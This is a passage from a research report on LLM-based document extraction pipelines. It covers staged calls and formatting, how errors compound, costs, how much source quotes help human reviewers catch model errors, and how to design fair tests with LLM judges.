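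Separate questions may still suit fields that call for judgement. Causal Map found that a follow-up call to check only whether one particular flag applied to each finished item was right in all 14 cases. The same model had got one of those cases wrong when it had to make about a dozen decisions at once. Extracting a customer's address from an electricity bill requires no such judgement, so a separate call adds little.

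### Reasoning first and formatting later

Many pipelines let the model answer in prose and then use a second call to turn the answer into JSON, in case a strict format interferes with the model's reasoning. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) found that strict formats could hurt performance on reasoning tasks but help with classification, where they keep the model to the permitted answers. Converting a prose answer afterwards gave almost the same accuracy as leaving it in prose.

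The two-step design still helps small open-weight models on hard problems. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six such models on mathematics, science and logic. Just asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it with constrained decoding lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Answering freely and reformatting in a second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before giving a single formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and worsened it in 11. Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy when they answered in JSON.

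Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found that JSON cut Haiku 4.5's accuracy on hard mathematics problems from 88.7% to 52.5% but did not affect Claude Sonnet 4.6. Reasoning first and formatting later raised Haiku's accuracy to about 82%. The Haiku result conflicts with that of Lee and colleagues, probably because Fan's schema asked for an account of the problem, the known values, the approach and every step with a verification. Much of Haiku's loss came from answers that hit the length limit. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with a limit high enough to prevent this, so the length limit doesn't fully explain the losses in weaker models.

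Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that earlier comparisons blamed the decoder for differences between prompts. With the same prompt and output format, constrained decoding matched or beat free decoding on eleven open models. They also give a short proof. Suppose the model's reasoning is fixed and the correct answer *y*\* is allowed. At each step, constrained decoding removes the forbidden tokens and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. If *Z* is the product, over all the steps of *y*\*, of the total probability of the allowed tokens, then

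P(*y*\* with the constraint) = P(*y*\* without it) / *Z*.

Since *Z* is at most 1, the constraint never makes the correct answer less likely. If a model gives the correct answer "12" a probability of 0.6 and forbidden tokens a total of 0.2, the constraint raises the probability of "12" to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

The proof does not cover cases where the source gives no value and the schema has no "not stated" option. The schema then excludes the correct answer, and the same rescaling makes an invented one more likely.

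None of these experiments involved filling in a form from a document, and Lee and colleagues expect smaller effects on simple extraction. *LitXBench* (2026), which extracts experiments from scientific papers, compared JSON output with program code. F1 differed by at most 0.04 for each of the six models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the models needed more attempts to produce valid JSON. Both formats are structured, so the small difference in F1 does not show how structured output compares with free text.

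Very large schemas cause a separate problem. When Ferguson and colleagues switched from describing the schema in the prompt to using the providers' own structured-output modes, the share of valid outputs in 210 extractions fell from 51% to 37%, and the best model's pass rate fell from 6.9% to 5.5%. Neither method produced a valid record for one schema, which had 369 fields.

A separate formatting call is therefore hard to justify for a strong current model that mostly copies stated facts into a modest form. It is worth testing with small open-weight models, and for fields that require calculation or weighing of evidence. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes an alternative in which the model reasons freely and the software switches on the format constraint only when the final answer begins. This adds 5 to 20 tokens instead of a whole call.

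### How errors pass from stage to stage

When each stage works only with what the previous one passed on, losses compound. Suppose a set of documents states 1,000 values. A selection step finds the passages for 92% of them, and the model extracts 95% of those correctly, along with 100 false entries. Then either a different model prunes the list at the rates Causal Map reported, or the same model prunes it and leaves twice as many errors. The calculation assumes that the same model also keeps 95% of the true entries, which Causal Map does not report.

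| Stage | True entries | False entries | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After extraction | 874 | 100 | 0.897 | 0.874 | 0.886 |
| After pruning by a different model | 830 | 30 | 0.965 | 0.830 | 0.892 |
| After pruning by the same model | 830 | 60 | 0.933 | 0.830 | 0.878 |

Each stage handles at least 92% of true values correctly, but the pipeline as a whole loses 17% of them. Nearly half of that loss happens during selection, and pruning cannot recover those values. When the same model does the pruning, it removes 40 false entries, but F1 is lower than without pruning.

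Errors also add up across the fields of one record. If each of *n* items is independently correct with probability *p*, all of them are correct with probability *p*^*n*, a standard formula given in *Toward Epistemic Stability* (Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues, 2026). Claude 3 Sonnet got 92.4% of background cells right in the sepsis papers, and each paper had 14 such cells. By the formula, 33% of the papers (0.924^14) would have a completely correct background record. The true share is probably higher because errors tend to cluster in difficult papers.

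Freeman and colleagues also found that a stage can lose information. They gave GPT-5 a long request for a software project plan. In the staged version, one call extracted the facts from the request and another wrote the plan from those facts alone. GPT-5, used as the judge, rated the staged plan better in 34 of 100 runs and the single-call plan better in 41. The extracted facts had left out requirements such as monitoring, documentation and security, so the final plan omitted them too. When the writing call also received the original request, the staged plan was rated better in 8 of 10 runs. All the runs used the same request, so the exact figures may not carry over to other tasks, but the remedy is easy to apply. In extraction, later stages would receive the source text as well as the earlier stage's notes.

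*EMRB* (2026) shows that an early stage can lower scores when nothing checks it. It tests stages separately with a recent model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, though the task is analysing radio signals, not documents. An initial survey of the signal raised the average score by 11.6 points, and a final check raised it by 13.0. Using both raised it by 17.6, less than the sum, because they corrected many of the same mistakes. At one difficulty level, however, the survey without the check scored 17.3 points below the version with no stages, because the survey led the model to list signal sources it couldn't tell apart. At another level, adding the check to the survey lowered the score by 5.7 points because the model used up its remaining steps re-examining an answer that was already right.

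### What the extra calls cost

The cost of a stage depends mainly on how much text the model rereads and how much it writes. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) gives prices for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap current model: $0.25 per million input tokens, $1.50 per million output tokens, and $0.025 per million for input that repeats from call to call. The table applies these prices to a hypothetical 10,000-token paper and a 40-field form that takes 1,000 tokens to fill in. Either check adds 400 tokens of verdicts.

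| Design | Input tokens per paper | Output tokens per paper | Cost per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 10,000 | 1,000 | $4.00 |
| One call, then a check that reads only the values and quotes | 14,000 | 1,400 | $5.60 |
| One call, then a check that rereads the paper | 21,000 | 1,400 | $7.35 |
| One call per field, with the discount for repeated text | 400,000 | 1,000 | $13.75 |
| One call per field, without the discount | 400,000 | 1,000 | $101.50 |

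Quotes make checking cheaper because the judge can read a few thousand tokens instead of the whole paper. The discount for repeated text makes a sevenfold difference to the cost of field-by-field extraction, but it usually applies only if the repeated text comes first in the prompt. Causal Map put the varying text first, so it could not use the discount.

Hidden reasoning can cost more than everything in the table, because some providers bill it as output. At 2,000 reasoning tokens per call, the single-call design would cost $3 more per 1,000 papers, and the field-by-field design $120 more. Reasoning made up 77% of Causal Map's bill. Minimising it reduced the bill by two thirds, and the model found more good items but confused cause and effect more often.

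A team can also check only the entries most likely to be wrong. Dunivin and colleagues sent their critic only the first stage's positive decisions, which made up 15% of the total. This avoided 85% of the calls that a full second reading would have needed, but the critic could not catch labels that the first stage had missed.

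## Do quotes help people catch the model's errors?

People check a model's entries faster against passages from the source than against the full document, with about the same overall accuracy. But a passage doesn't reveal an error if the evidence of it is elsewhere in the document, and in one experiment people missed more wrong answers when the model had highlighted its evidence. Companies that sell extraction tools sound more confident. Elicit, whose software fills in tables from research papers, says the quotes, tables or figures behind every value are one click away, "so verification doesn't offset time savings".

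### Full text, passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of that claim. They recruited 162 members of the US public and showed them tables based on three news articles about threatened animals. Each table had five fields, such as the location of the study and its main finding. Participants marked each of the 15 answers as correct or incorrect. About 30% of the answers were plausible but false, written by a small open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B, on the team's instructions. For example, the false location for a study in Scotland was Alberta, Canada.

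Each participant had one kind of help. A third could open the whole article as a PDF. Another third saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked closest to the field and the answer. The rest saw an explanation of the answer written by GPT-OSS-20B.

| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
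| Answers accepted (ideally about 70%) | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (derived) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Correct answers rejected (derived) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The article shows only in a chart what share of the wrong answers people caught, but this can be calculated from the other figures. It is (*A* − *C* + *w*) / (2*w*), where *w* is the share of answers that are wrong, *A* the share of judgements that are right and *C* the share of answers accepted. For explanations, that gives (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 41%.

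The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and the three groups were equally confident in their judgements. Overall accuracy understates the harm done by explanations, because when most answers are correct, people who accept nearly everything are usually right. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which explanations raised agreement with a model whether or not it was right, and argues for measuring whether a justification helps people tell correct answers from wrong ones. By that standard, passages and full text did equally well. The average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong ones caught was 82% for both, compared with 69% for explanations. Passages made people more suspicious of all answers than full text did, but no better at telling which were wrong.

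At the same rates, a table of 1,000 values with 50 errors would still contain 13 errors after reviewers checked it against the full text, 10 after they used passages and 30 after they used explanations. Reviewers using passages would also reject about 150 correct values. They would check the table in 9.2 hours instead of 12.7, but looking up every rejected value in the full document would bring the total to about 11.6 hours and cancel most of the time saved.

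For fields with simple answers, such as a location, the type of help made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but not significantly (p = 0.08 after correction).

The passages in the experiment probably helped people catch errors more than model-written quotes would. A search for "Alberta, Canada" in an article about Scotland returns paragraphs about Scotland, which reveal the error. A model that has to support a wrong value it entered will quote the wording that fits that value best. The passages were also whole paragraphs, which provide more context than a short quote.

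The test was unusually hard on explanations, however. The team told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but the prompt asked the model to justify the answer whether it was right or wrong. Some explanations still described the answer as wrong. A prompt that asked for a real check might have misled fewer people.

### What a quote leaves out

A quote exposes a misread number: if the table says 59 °C and the quote says "reaching 95 °C", anyone can see the mistake. Other errors leave no trace in it:

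- **An omitted record.** A trial compares three drugs, the model lists two, and both rows have genuine quotes.
- **A contradicting passage.** The model quotes the abstract's figure of 42 patients, but a correction on the last page lowers it to 40.
- **A missing qualification.** The model quotes "the drug reduced mortality" from a sentence that continues "only in patients under 65".

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, includes a real case in which a quote left out an important qualification. A meme quoted a passage to claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The original passage said that this might be true of badly placed windmills, but that one on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. Displaying the sentences around each quote would expose many such omissions, though it wouldn't reveal a correction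 twenty pages later.

Quotes help least with omissions, because a missing value has no quote. Li and colleagues found that models extracting trial data were precise but consistently left out key information. A reviewer who looked only at the entries and their quotes could not have found those omissions. Similarly, a reviewer has to search the document to tell whether an entry of "not stated" is wrong. Causal Map requires the model to quote the nearest candidate when it answers "none", which gives the reviewer something to check, but the reviewer still relies on the model to find the relevant passage.

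Professionals also miss omissions when they check extracted data. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) followed six medical reviews in which Claude models drafted the data and a person verified them. A separate team extracted the same data by hand. Across 9,341 items, the assisted process was 91.0% accurate, compared with 89.0% for manual extraction, and saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

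In the assisted tables, 99.2% of the values were right, but the process found only 89.4% of those it should have. For every 1,000 values it should have found, it missed about 106 and added only about 7 false ones. The human-only process also missed many values, finding 86.5%. The study compared whole workflows, so it doesn't show what displaying quotes contributed. The results do suggest that better quotes would have helped reviewers catch few additional false entries, because so few remained.

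### Showing reviewers the omissions

Software can also show the reviewer what the model left out. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that splits a model's answer into claims and matches them with claims and evidence from the source papers. The interface marks claims in the answer that seem to have no support, and lists in red the relevant claims from the papers that the answer omitted.

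In a test of PaperTrail, 26 researchers at NASA each edited two texts of about 300 words that a model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one text and a simpler interface for the other. The simpler interface displayed the verbatim source text behind a sentence when the user clicked on it, so the study compares two ways of displaying evidence and has no condition without evidence.

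With PaperTrail, average trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.015), but people didn't edit more. On a measure where 1 means an unchanged text, the edited versions scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants' confidence in their work didn't change significantly either.

Over half of the participants blamed time pressure. The guideline was 20 minutes per task, and the system took about 90 seconds to answer a question. One participant said the short time had made them depend on the AI more and check it less. Participants also rated PaperTrail as harder to use.

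Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't assess the quality of the edits. Their result shows that distrust didn't lead to more rewriting, but the display may still have helped, because the same amount of editing could have removed more errors with one interface than with the other.

The list of omissions can be incomplete, so a reviewer can't treat an empty list as proof that nothing is missing. In separate tests, the software's claim-extraction step recovered 62% of the reference claims in one dataset and 88% in another. The 62% may be too low, because a language model wrote that dataset's reference claims.

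### Does visible evidence make people check less?

The clearest evidence that quotes can help people catch a model's errors comes from *HoT* (2025), which describes a prompting method called Highlighted Chain of Thought. The model repeats the question with tags around the key facts and tags the parts of its answer that use them, and software displays the tagged text as highlights. In a test with 63 students, some saw answers with highlights and others saw the same answers without them. The questions involved arithmetic or reading comprehension, and half of the answers in the pool were wrong.

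| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.3 s | 62.4 s |
| Correct answers recognised | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers caught | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students with highlights worked faster and missed more errors. Individual results varied widely. If the two groups were about the same size, the drop in errors caught is probably real, but the gain on correct answers could easily be due to chance.

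*HoT* points out that models are usually right, so highlights might still raise the overall share of right judgements. On these figures they would if fewer than about a quarter of the answers were wrong. But a reviewer's job is to find the errors, and in a table with 50 wrong values, a reviewer would miss about 23 with highlights and about 14 without them.

These results seem to conflict with those of Irons and colleagues, whose participants accepted fewer answers when they saw passages. The source of the evidence may explain the difference. In *HoT*, the model that wrote the answer also chose the highlights, whereas Irons and colleagues used passages picked by a keyword search. A quote requirement is closer to *HoT* because the model chooses the quotes, although highlights also draw attention to parts of the model's reasoning, which a bare quote does not. No study in this report compared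 the two sources directly.

*Show me the evidence* reports more encouraging results. Its 208 participants each saw an AI's verdicts on eight claims and decided whether to use each verdict or do more research. For each claim, they could open two evidence documents in the same window. Almost two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and three never opened any. In earlier studies the article cites, only 10 to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources.

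A written explanation made people less likely to open all the evidence. Without one, 83% did so, compared with 55 to 57% of those who had one. Even so, people with explanations were not significantly more likely to accept a wrong verdict, and the overall rate of accepting one was 36%. Everyone could read the evidence, so the study can't show how many wrong verdicts people would have accepted without the evidence.

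The study design also encouraged people to read the evidence. The instructions described it as reasonably reliable, the documents were short, and people had up to five minutes per claim. Irons and colleagues excluded participants who rarely opened the supporting information, so their results apply to people who look at the evidence, which someone with thousands of rows to approve may not do.

An older trial without AI tested whether links to the source make checking more accurate. *A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019) compared three ways for pairs of people to extract data from medical papers. In two of them, one person extracted the data and the other checked it, with or without software that marked where each item came from. In the third, both people extracted the data independently and then resolved any disagreements in what they had extracted.

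The error rate was 17% with the marks, 16% without them and 15% with independent extraction. The marks did not improve accuracy, and using them took 20 minutes longer per paper than ordinary checking. Saldanha, Smith and colleagues had reported about the same total time with and without the marks in an earlier conference abstract on the trial, *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*. The time saving in its title is relative to independent extraction. People had to place the marks by hand, which a model would do for them, so the extra 20 minutes may not apply to AI tools.

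None of these experiments tested a signal that a quote matches the source verbatim, such as a green tick beside it. A reviewer could easily take the tick to mean that the value is right. A label such as "quote found in document" would at least describe what the software had checked.

### Which fields still need the whole document?

A quote is usually enough to check a fact stated in one place, such as a study's location or the date of an inspection. The reviewer should see the surrounding paragraph in the same window, and the full document should be one click away. Given the results for explanations, it makes sense to hide the model's reasoning until the reviewer has decided.

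Someone still needs to read the document, or at least every section that could contain the answer, for several kinds of field:

- lists that must be complete, such as treatment groups, outcomes or side effects
- entries of "not stated" in fields that matter
- values that another passage may revise, such as the number of patients analysed
- summaries and judgements that draw on several sections, such as a trial's risk of bias

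In *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (2025), Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues compared Elicit with human extraction on 20 trials. They concluded that a person may need to complete the fields for the intervention and its effect. Li and colleagues likewise recommend three levels of automation, depending on how complex and risky a type of data is.

For the most important fields, the reviewer can extract the value before seeing the model's answer. The model's choice of quote then can't influence the reviewer, who may also find values that the model missed. *Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi-automated second reviewer* found that Elicit was right 81.4% of the time and human reviewers 86.7%, and that whenever the two extracted the same information, it was correct. However, the reviewer has to read the whole document, and the 2019 trial suggests that the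 gain may be small: independent extraction took 46 minutes longer per paper than checking with marked sources and lowered the error rate by two percentage points. The trial report recommended reserving independent extraction for complex items.

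## What would a fair test of these methods measure?

A fair test would vary quotes and checking stages separately, on the same documents and models, and would count invented values in fields known to have no answer. It would also compare systems when they answer the same share of fields, because a system can invent fewer values by answering fewer fields. No published study appears to do all of this.

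### Six conditions and a control

The test needs three prompts: one that asks for only the value, one that asks for the value and then a quote, and one that asks for the quote and then the value. Each prompt is tested in two ways. With one call, the model's first record is final. With several calls, the same model then receives the document and its record, and confirms or deletes each value. Every test uses the same schema, which allows "not stated" in every field.

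| Comparison | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| One call: no quote against a quote after the value | The effect of being told to quote |
| One call: quote after the value against quote before it | The effect of writing the value with the quote already in view |
| No quotes: one call against several | The effect of checking alone |
| Several calls: no quotes against quotes | Whether quotes improve the result when there is a check |
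| Several calls against the control | Whether checking does more than the extra computation would |

The clinical self-verification study didn't test pruning without quotes. In the conditions with quotes, testers should also score each record twice, before and after code deletes the values whose quotes don't match the source text. Otherwise they can't tell whether an improvement came from the prompt or from the deletions.

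The control repeats the plain extraction, using the same number of tokens as the method being tested, and takes the most common answer for each field. It is necessary because a second call gives the model more computation, which can raise accuracy regardless of the prompt.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, shows how much such a control can change the result. The paper audits nine studies of multi-agent systems, in which some model calls read the output of others. The multi-agent system beat a single plain answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared when it was compared with repeated sampling instead. In one study, a debate among five copies of a model averaged 71.5% accuracy, compared with 67.0% for a single answer and 74.7% for a vote over five answers. The vote used the debaters' opening answers, so it took less computation than the debate.

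A staged pipeline and its control rarely use exactly the same amount of computation, so what a result shows depends on which used more. If the pipeline beats a control that used at least as much, it has a real advantage over that control. If it fails to beat a control that used no more, the stages added nothing. If it beats a control that used less, the extra computation could explain the win.

Equalising computation is harder with commercial models. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single models and multi-agent systems the same budget of reasoning tokens for questions that require several steps. The single model was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning. But when they set a budget for Gemini 2.5, the visible reasoning from a single call stopped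 well short of it, while several calls under the same budget produced more. Testers should therefore match the number of tokens the systems actually used, as far as the provider reports it.

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to include documents of different lengths. When one model call passes notes to the next, the notes can't contain more information about the answer than the text they came from. Splitting the task into stages can still help if the model uses a long text badly, so a test on abstracts alone might miss the main benefit of staging.

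*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study on tax decisions, offers a good template for the control. The study sets its main comparison before anyone sees the results. The single-call prompt gets extra instructions, examples and working space until its token use is within 10% of the staged system's. This tuning uses only development cases, and the comparison then runs five times on 40 other cases.

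A fair test would also try more than one wording of the quote requirement, because a single weak prompt can make the whole method look weak. Zhang and colleagues changed one instruction in their system for clinical questions, from asking for a short verbatim passage to asking for one that supports every point of the claim. The share of quoted claims with full support rose for all 14 models, by an average of 11.3 percentage points.

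### Which outcomes to report

A test can easily measure the form of an answer instead of its content. In *Prompt Framing and Evidence Requirement for AI-Generated Educational Responses in Dental Education*, Hung, Ward and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 about preparing a tooth for a filling. They independently varied whether the question emphasised the patient or the student's skill and whether it asked for citations to peer-reviewed research. Citations appeared in 19 of 20 answers when the prompt asked for them and in 5 of 20 when it didn't. Nobody checked whether the cited papers existed or supported the answers, and GPT-5 had no browsing tool to look them up.

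Five raters scored answers slightly higher for factuality when the prompt requested citations, 2.78 against 2.64 out of 3 (p = 0.02). However, the raters did not agree on factuality (the reliability of their average score was −0.16, where 1 is perfect). They didn't know which prompt had produced an answer, but they could see its citations, which may have made it look more accurate. Hung and colleagues treat the result as exploratory. An extraction study that reported only how many values came with a quote would not show whether the values were correct either.

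A fair test would report at least seven outcomes separately:

| Outcome | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Invented values | Share of absent fields in which the model enters a value |
| Wrong values | Share of stated fields in which the value is incorrect |
| Omissions | Share of stated fields left blank |
| Coverage | Share of all fields in which the model enters a value |
| Verbatim match | Share of quotes that occur in the source |
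| Support | Share of entered values whose quotes justify them |
| Agreement between runs | Share of fields with the same entry every time |

Of the 117 publications that Schmidt and colleagues reviewed, 99 did not report the counts of true and false positives and negatives behind such figures.

A single combined score can hide whether a method reduced hallucination. *ExtractBench: A Benchmark for Schema-Guided Enterprise Document Extraction* (2026), a different work from Ferguson and colleagues' benchmark of the same name, counts a correct blank as a success in both precision and recall, and a value invented for a blank field as a failure in both. This rewards appropriate abstention, but an omission, a wrong value and an invention all lower the score by the same amount, so the score can't show which of them a method reduced. An entirely blank form would also score 0.2 if a fifth of the fields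 were absent from the source, and 0.6 if three fifths were.

Overall results can also vary between runs. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same test three times, 37.1%, 43.4% and 43.2% of Claude Opus 5's claims had a verbatim quote and full support.

To count invented values, testers have to know which fields have no answer in the text, and the surest way is to delete the answer. Deng and colleagues trained models on matched inputs with and without the evidence, and the same pairing would work for testing. Each field would be tested once with its answer in the text and once without it. If the model still entered the true value after the deletion, it must have remembered it, guessed it or worked it out from remaining clues. The test should also include fields that were absent from the start, since a report that never mentions its funder may read differently from one with a sentence removed.

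### Accuracy at equal coverage

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that withholding answers at random lowers the hallucination rate without improving any decision. Suppose, for example, that a form has 1,000 fields and the documents state 800 of them.

| System | Values entered | Correct | Wrong | Invented | Accuracy of entered values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
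| Plain prompt | 800 | 720 | 40 | 40 | 90.0% |
| Plain prompt, half the entries deleted at random | 400 | 360 | 20 | 20 | 90.0% |
| Quote requirement | 600 | 560 | 20 | 20 | 93.3% |
| Plain prompt, 600 most confident entries | 600 | 564 | 18 | 18 | 94.0% |

Suppose a system's output is 90% accurate and contains 40 invented values. Deleting half the entries at random would cut the invented values to 20, but the remaining entries would still be 90% accurate, so the system would be no better at telling true values from false ones.

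The quote requirement also halves the inventions and raises accuracy to 93.3%. But comparing this with the full plain output is unfair, because the plain prompt answered 200 more fields, probably including harder ones. The plain prompt's 600 most confident entries are 94.0% accurate. In this example, the quotes did no more than a simple confidence threshold would have, at extra cost.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives the general formulas. Each answer has a confidence score, and the system keeps those that score at least *τ*:

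- coverage(*τ*) = answers kept / all cases
- risk(*τ*) = errors among the answers kept / answers kept

Raising the threshold *τ* lowers coverage and, if the confidence score is informative, lowers risk too. Plotting risk against coverage for every *τ* gives a curve, and the better method has the lower curve. A quote requirement usually gives a single point. When one method gives only a point, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* adjusts the other method's threshold until both have the same coverage, then compares their risk.

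Testers should set coverage no higher than the share of fields that have an answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* reports risk at 80% and 90% coverage. In the example above, a system with 90% coverage would have to enter 900 values when the documents contain only 800, so at least 100 would be invented.

### How many fields the test needs

Inventions are rare with good models, so a small test can easily miss a large relative improvement. Suppose a plain prompt invents a value in 5% of absent fields and a quote requirement halves that to 2.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, with independent samples, the number of absent fields in each condition is

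*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ is 0.05 and *p*₂ is 0.025. This gives 7.84 × 0.0719 / 0.000625, or about 900. If a fifth of all fields are absent, each condition needs about 4,500 fields. With a 40-field form, that means about 113 documents.

However, errors cluster in difficult documents, so fields from one document are not independent. The standard correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of absent fields per document and *ρ* is the correlation between errors on those fields. With eight absent fields per document and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.7, and the test needs about 190 documents. Running the model five times on each document would measure its consistency but would not replace additional documents.

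The dental study ignored this kind of grouping. Its 40 answers came from only ten topics, each asked about in four ways, but the analysis treated them as 40 independent observations. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that this may have overstated the precision of their results.

Using the same documents in every condition can reduce the number of absent fields needed, because each field is then compared with itself. If the quote requirement removed half the invented values and never caused a new one, a little over 300 absent fields would be enough before correcting for grouping. If the invented values under the two prompts fell in unrelated fields, the test would still need about 900. Testing whether quotes help more with a check than without one takes roughly twice as many fields per condition for an effect of the same size, because it compares two differences, each with its own error.

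### Flaws in the answer key and the prompts

Errors in the reference data can make an improvement look smaller than it is. *VAREX* (2026), a benchmark for extracting structured data from documents, found 91 documents, about 5% of its total, on which none of 18 models got a perfect score. The main reason was mistakes left in the reference answers, not the difficulty of the documents.

Suppose annotators overlooked the answer in 2% of the fields they marked as absent, and the model finds 90% of those answers under both prompts. These correct values would count as inventions, so true invention rates of 5% and 2.5% would appear as 6.7% and 4.25%. A method that halved inventions would seem to cut them by only 37%, and detecting the smaller difference would take about 1,350 absent fields per condition instead of 900.

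Li and colleagues recorded only the measurements and outcomes that six published meta-analyses had used. This suited their purpose, but a paper may still report an outcome that is missing from their reference set.

Reviewers can correct many errors in the answer key by rereading the document wherever any condition disagrees with the key. They should not know which condition produced each value, and they should apply the same procedure to all conditions. Rechecking only the errors of a favoured method would raise only that method's score.

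A similar problem arises when researchers refine prompts on the documents they later use for scoring. Schmidt and colleagues found that publications on language models often did not make clear how many texts were used to develop the prompt, or whether the reported results included them. Seven of the 13 publications that relied on prompts without worked examples also gave too little information about the prompts and settings for others to repeat the work. Using separate documents for development and scoring solves the overlap problem. Every condition should also get the same amount of tuning, since a carefully refined prompt that asks for quotes would probably beat a hastily written plain one even if the quotes had no effect.

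The documents should also be private or newer than the models' training data, and some should contain altered facts to reveal when a model answers from memory.

### Can a language model judge support?

Code can measure most of the outcomes, but researchers usually have a language model judge whether the text supports each value, because people can't read thousands of values in every condition.

Several studies have compared such judges with people. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) used a model to classify citations from AI systems that search the web. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) used three models to decide whether such systems' claims were supported. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge with expert readers of long research reports. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) tested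 open-weight models on passages meant to explain decisions of the European Court of Human Rights.

| Study | What the judge decided | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Whether a value matches the reference answer | 96% |
| Zhang and colleagues | How far quotes support a clinical claim | 91% and 89% (kappa 0.86 and 0.81) |
| *Verified Misguidance* | Five properties of citations | Kappa 0.79–0.88 |
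| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | Whether a claim has support | 80–95% |
| Hwang and colleagues | Whether citations fully support a claim | 69% |
| *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* | Whether a passage is sufficient, and whether it supports the outcome | Mostly kappa 0.2–0.4 at best |

Agreement tends to be lower for more complicated judgements, although the studies used different judges and samples. The legal study had only 30 documents, too few for a reliable estimate. The 96% in the study by Li and colleagues comes from the easiest task. Their judge, Gemini, received the extracted value and the reference answer but not the trial report, so it could check whether the two matched, but not whether the value was missing from the report. Gemini was also one of the three models under test, though it wasn't shown which model had produced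 each value.

The clinical study comes closest to checking an extracted value against its quote. Its judge agreed with each of two people about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa 0.85). Both people were among the article's authors, though, and the sample was only 70 pairs of claims and quotes, which leaves a margin of error of about 7 percentage points at 90% agreement.

Judges err in different directions. In the clinical study, the judge was stricter than the person in all 14 disagreements, while in the study by Hwang and colleagues, the judge was usually more lenient. Researchers therefore have to measure their own judge's bias on their own data instead of using a correction from another study.

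The choice of judge can also change a result substantially. The share of GPT-5.4's quoted claims judged to have full support was 76.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, 76.3% with GPT-5-mini and 64.1% with Grok 4.3. Conditions can be meaningfully compared only if the same judge scores all of them, and rescoring them with a second judge can show whether the ranking holds.

If a judge accepts a share *s* of the quotes that truly support their values and rejects a share *c* of those that don't, the measured difference between two conditions is the true difference multiplied by *s* + *c* − 1. With both at 0.9, a real gain of 10 points would appear as 8. The problem is more serious if the judge's accuracy varies between conditions. For example, if one prompt produces longer quotes than another and the judge is more likely to accept long quotes, the results could show a gain where none exists.

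People should therefore check a random sample from every condition with quotes, rather than one pooled sample. With 200 values per condition and agreement near 90%, the margin of error would be about 4 points. These checkers also need relevant expertise. Hwang and colleagues had experts and the judge compare reports by how well citations supported their claims. The judge agreed with the experts in 63% of comparisons when the questions were close to the experts' fields, but in only 53% when the experts had written the questions about topics they knew intimately. Both samples were small, but a judge that satisfies a general reader may still miss what a specialist would notice in a trial report.
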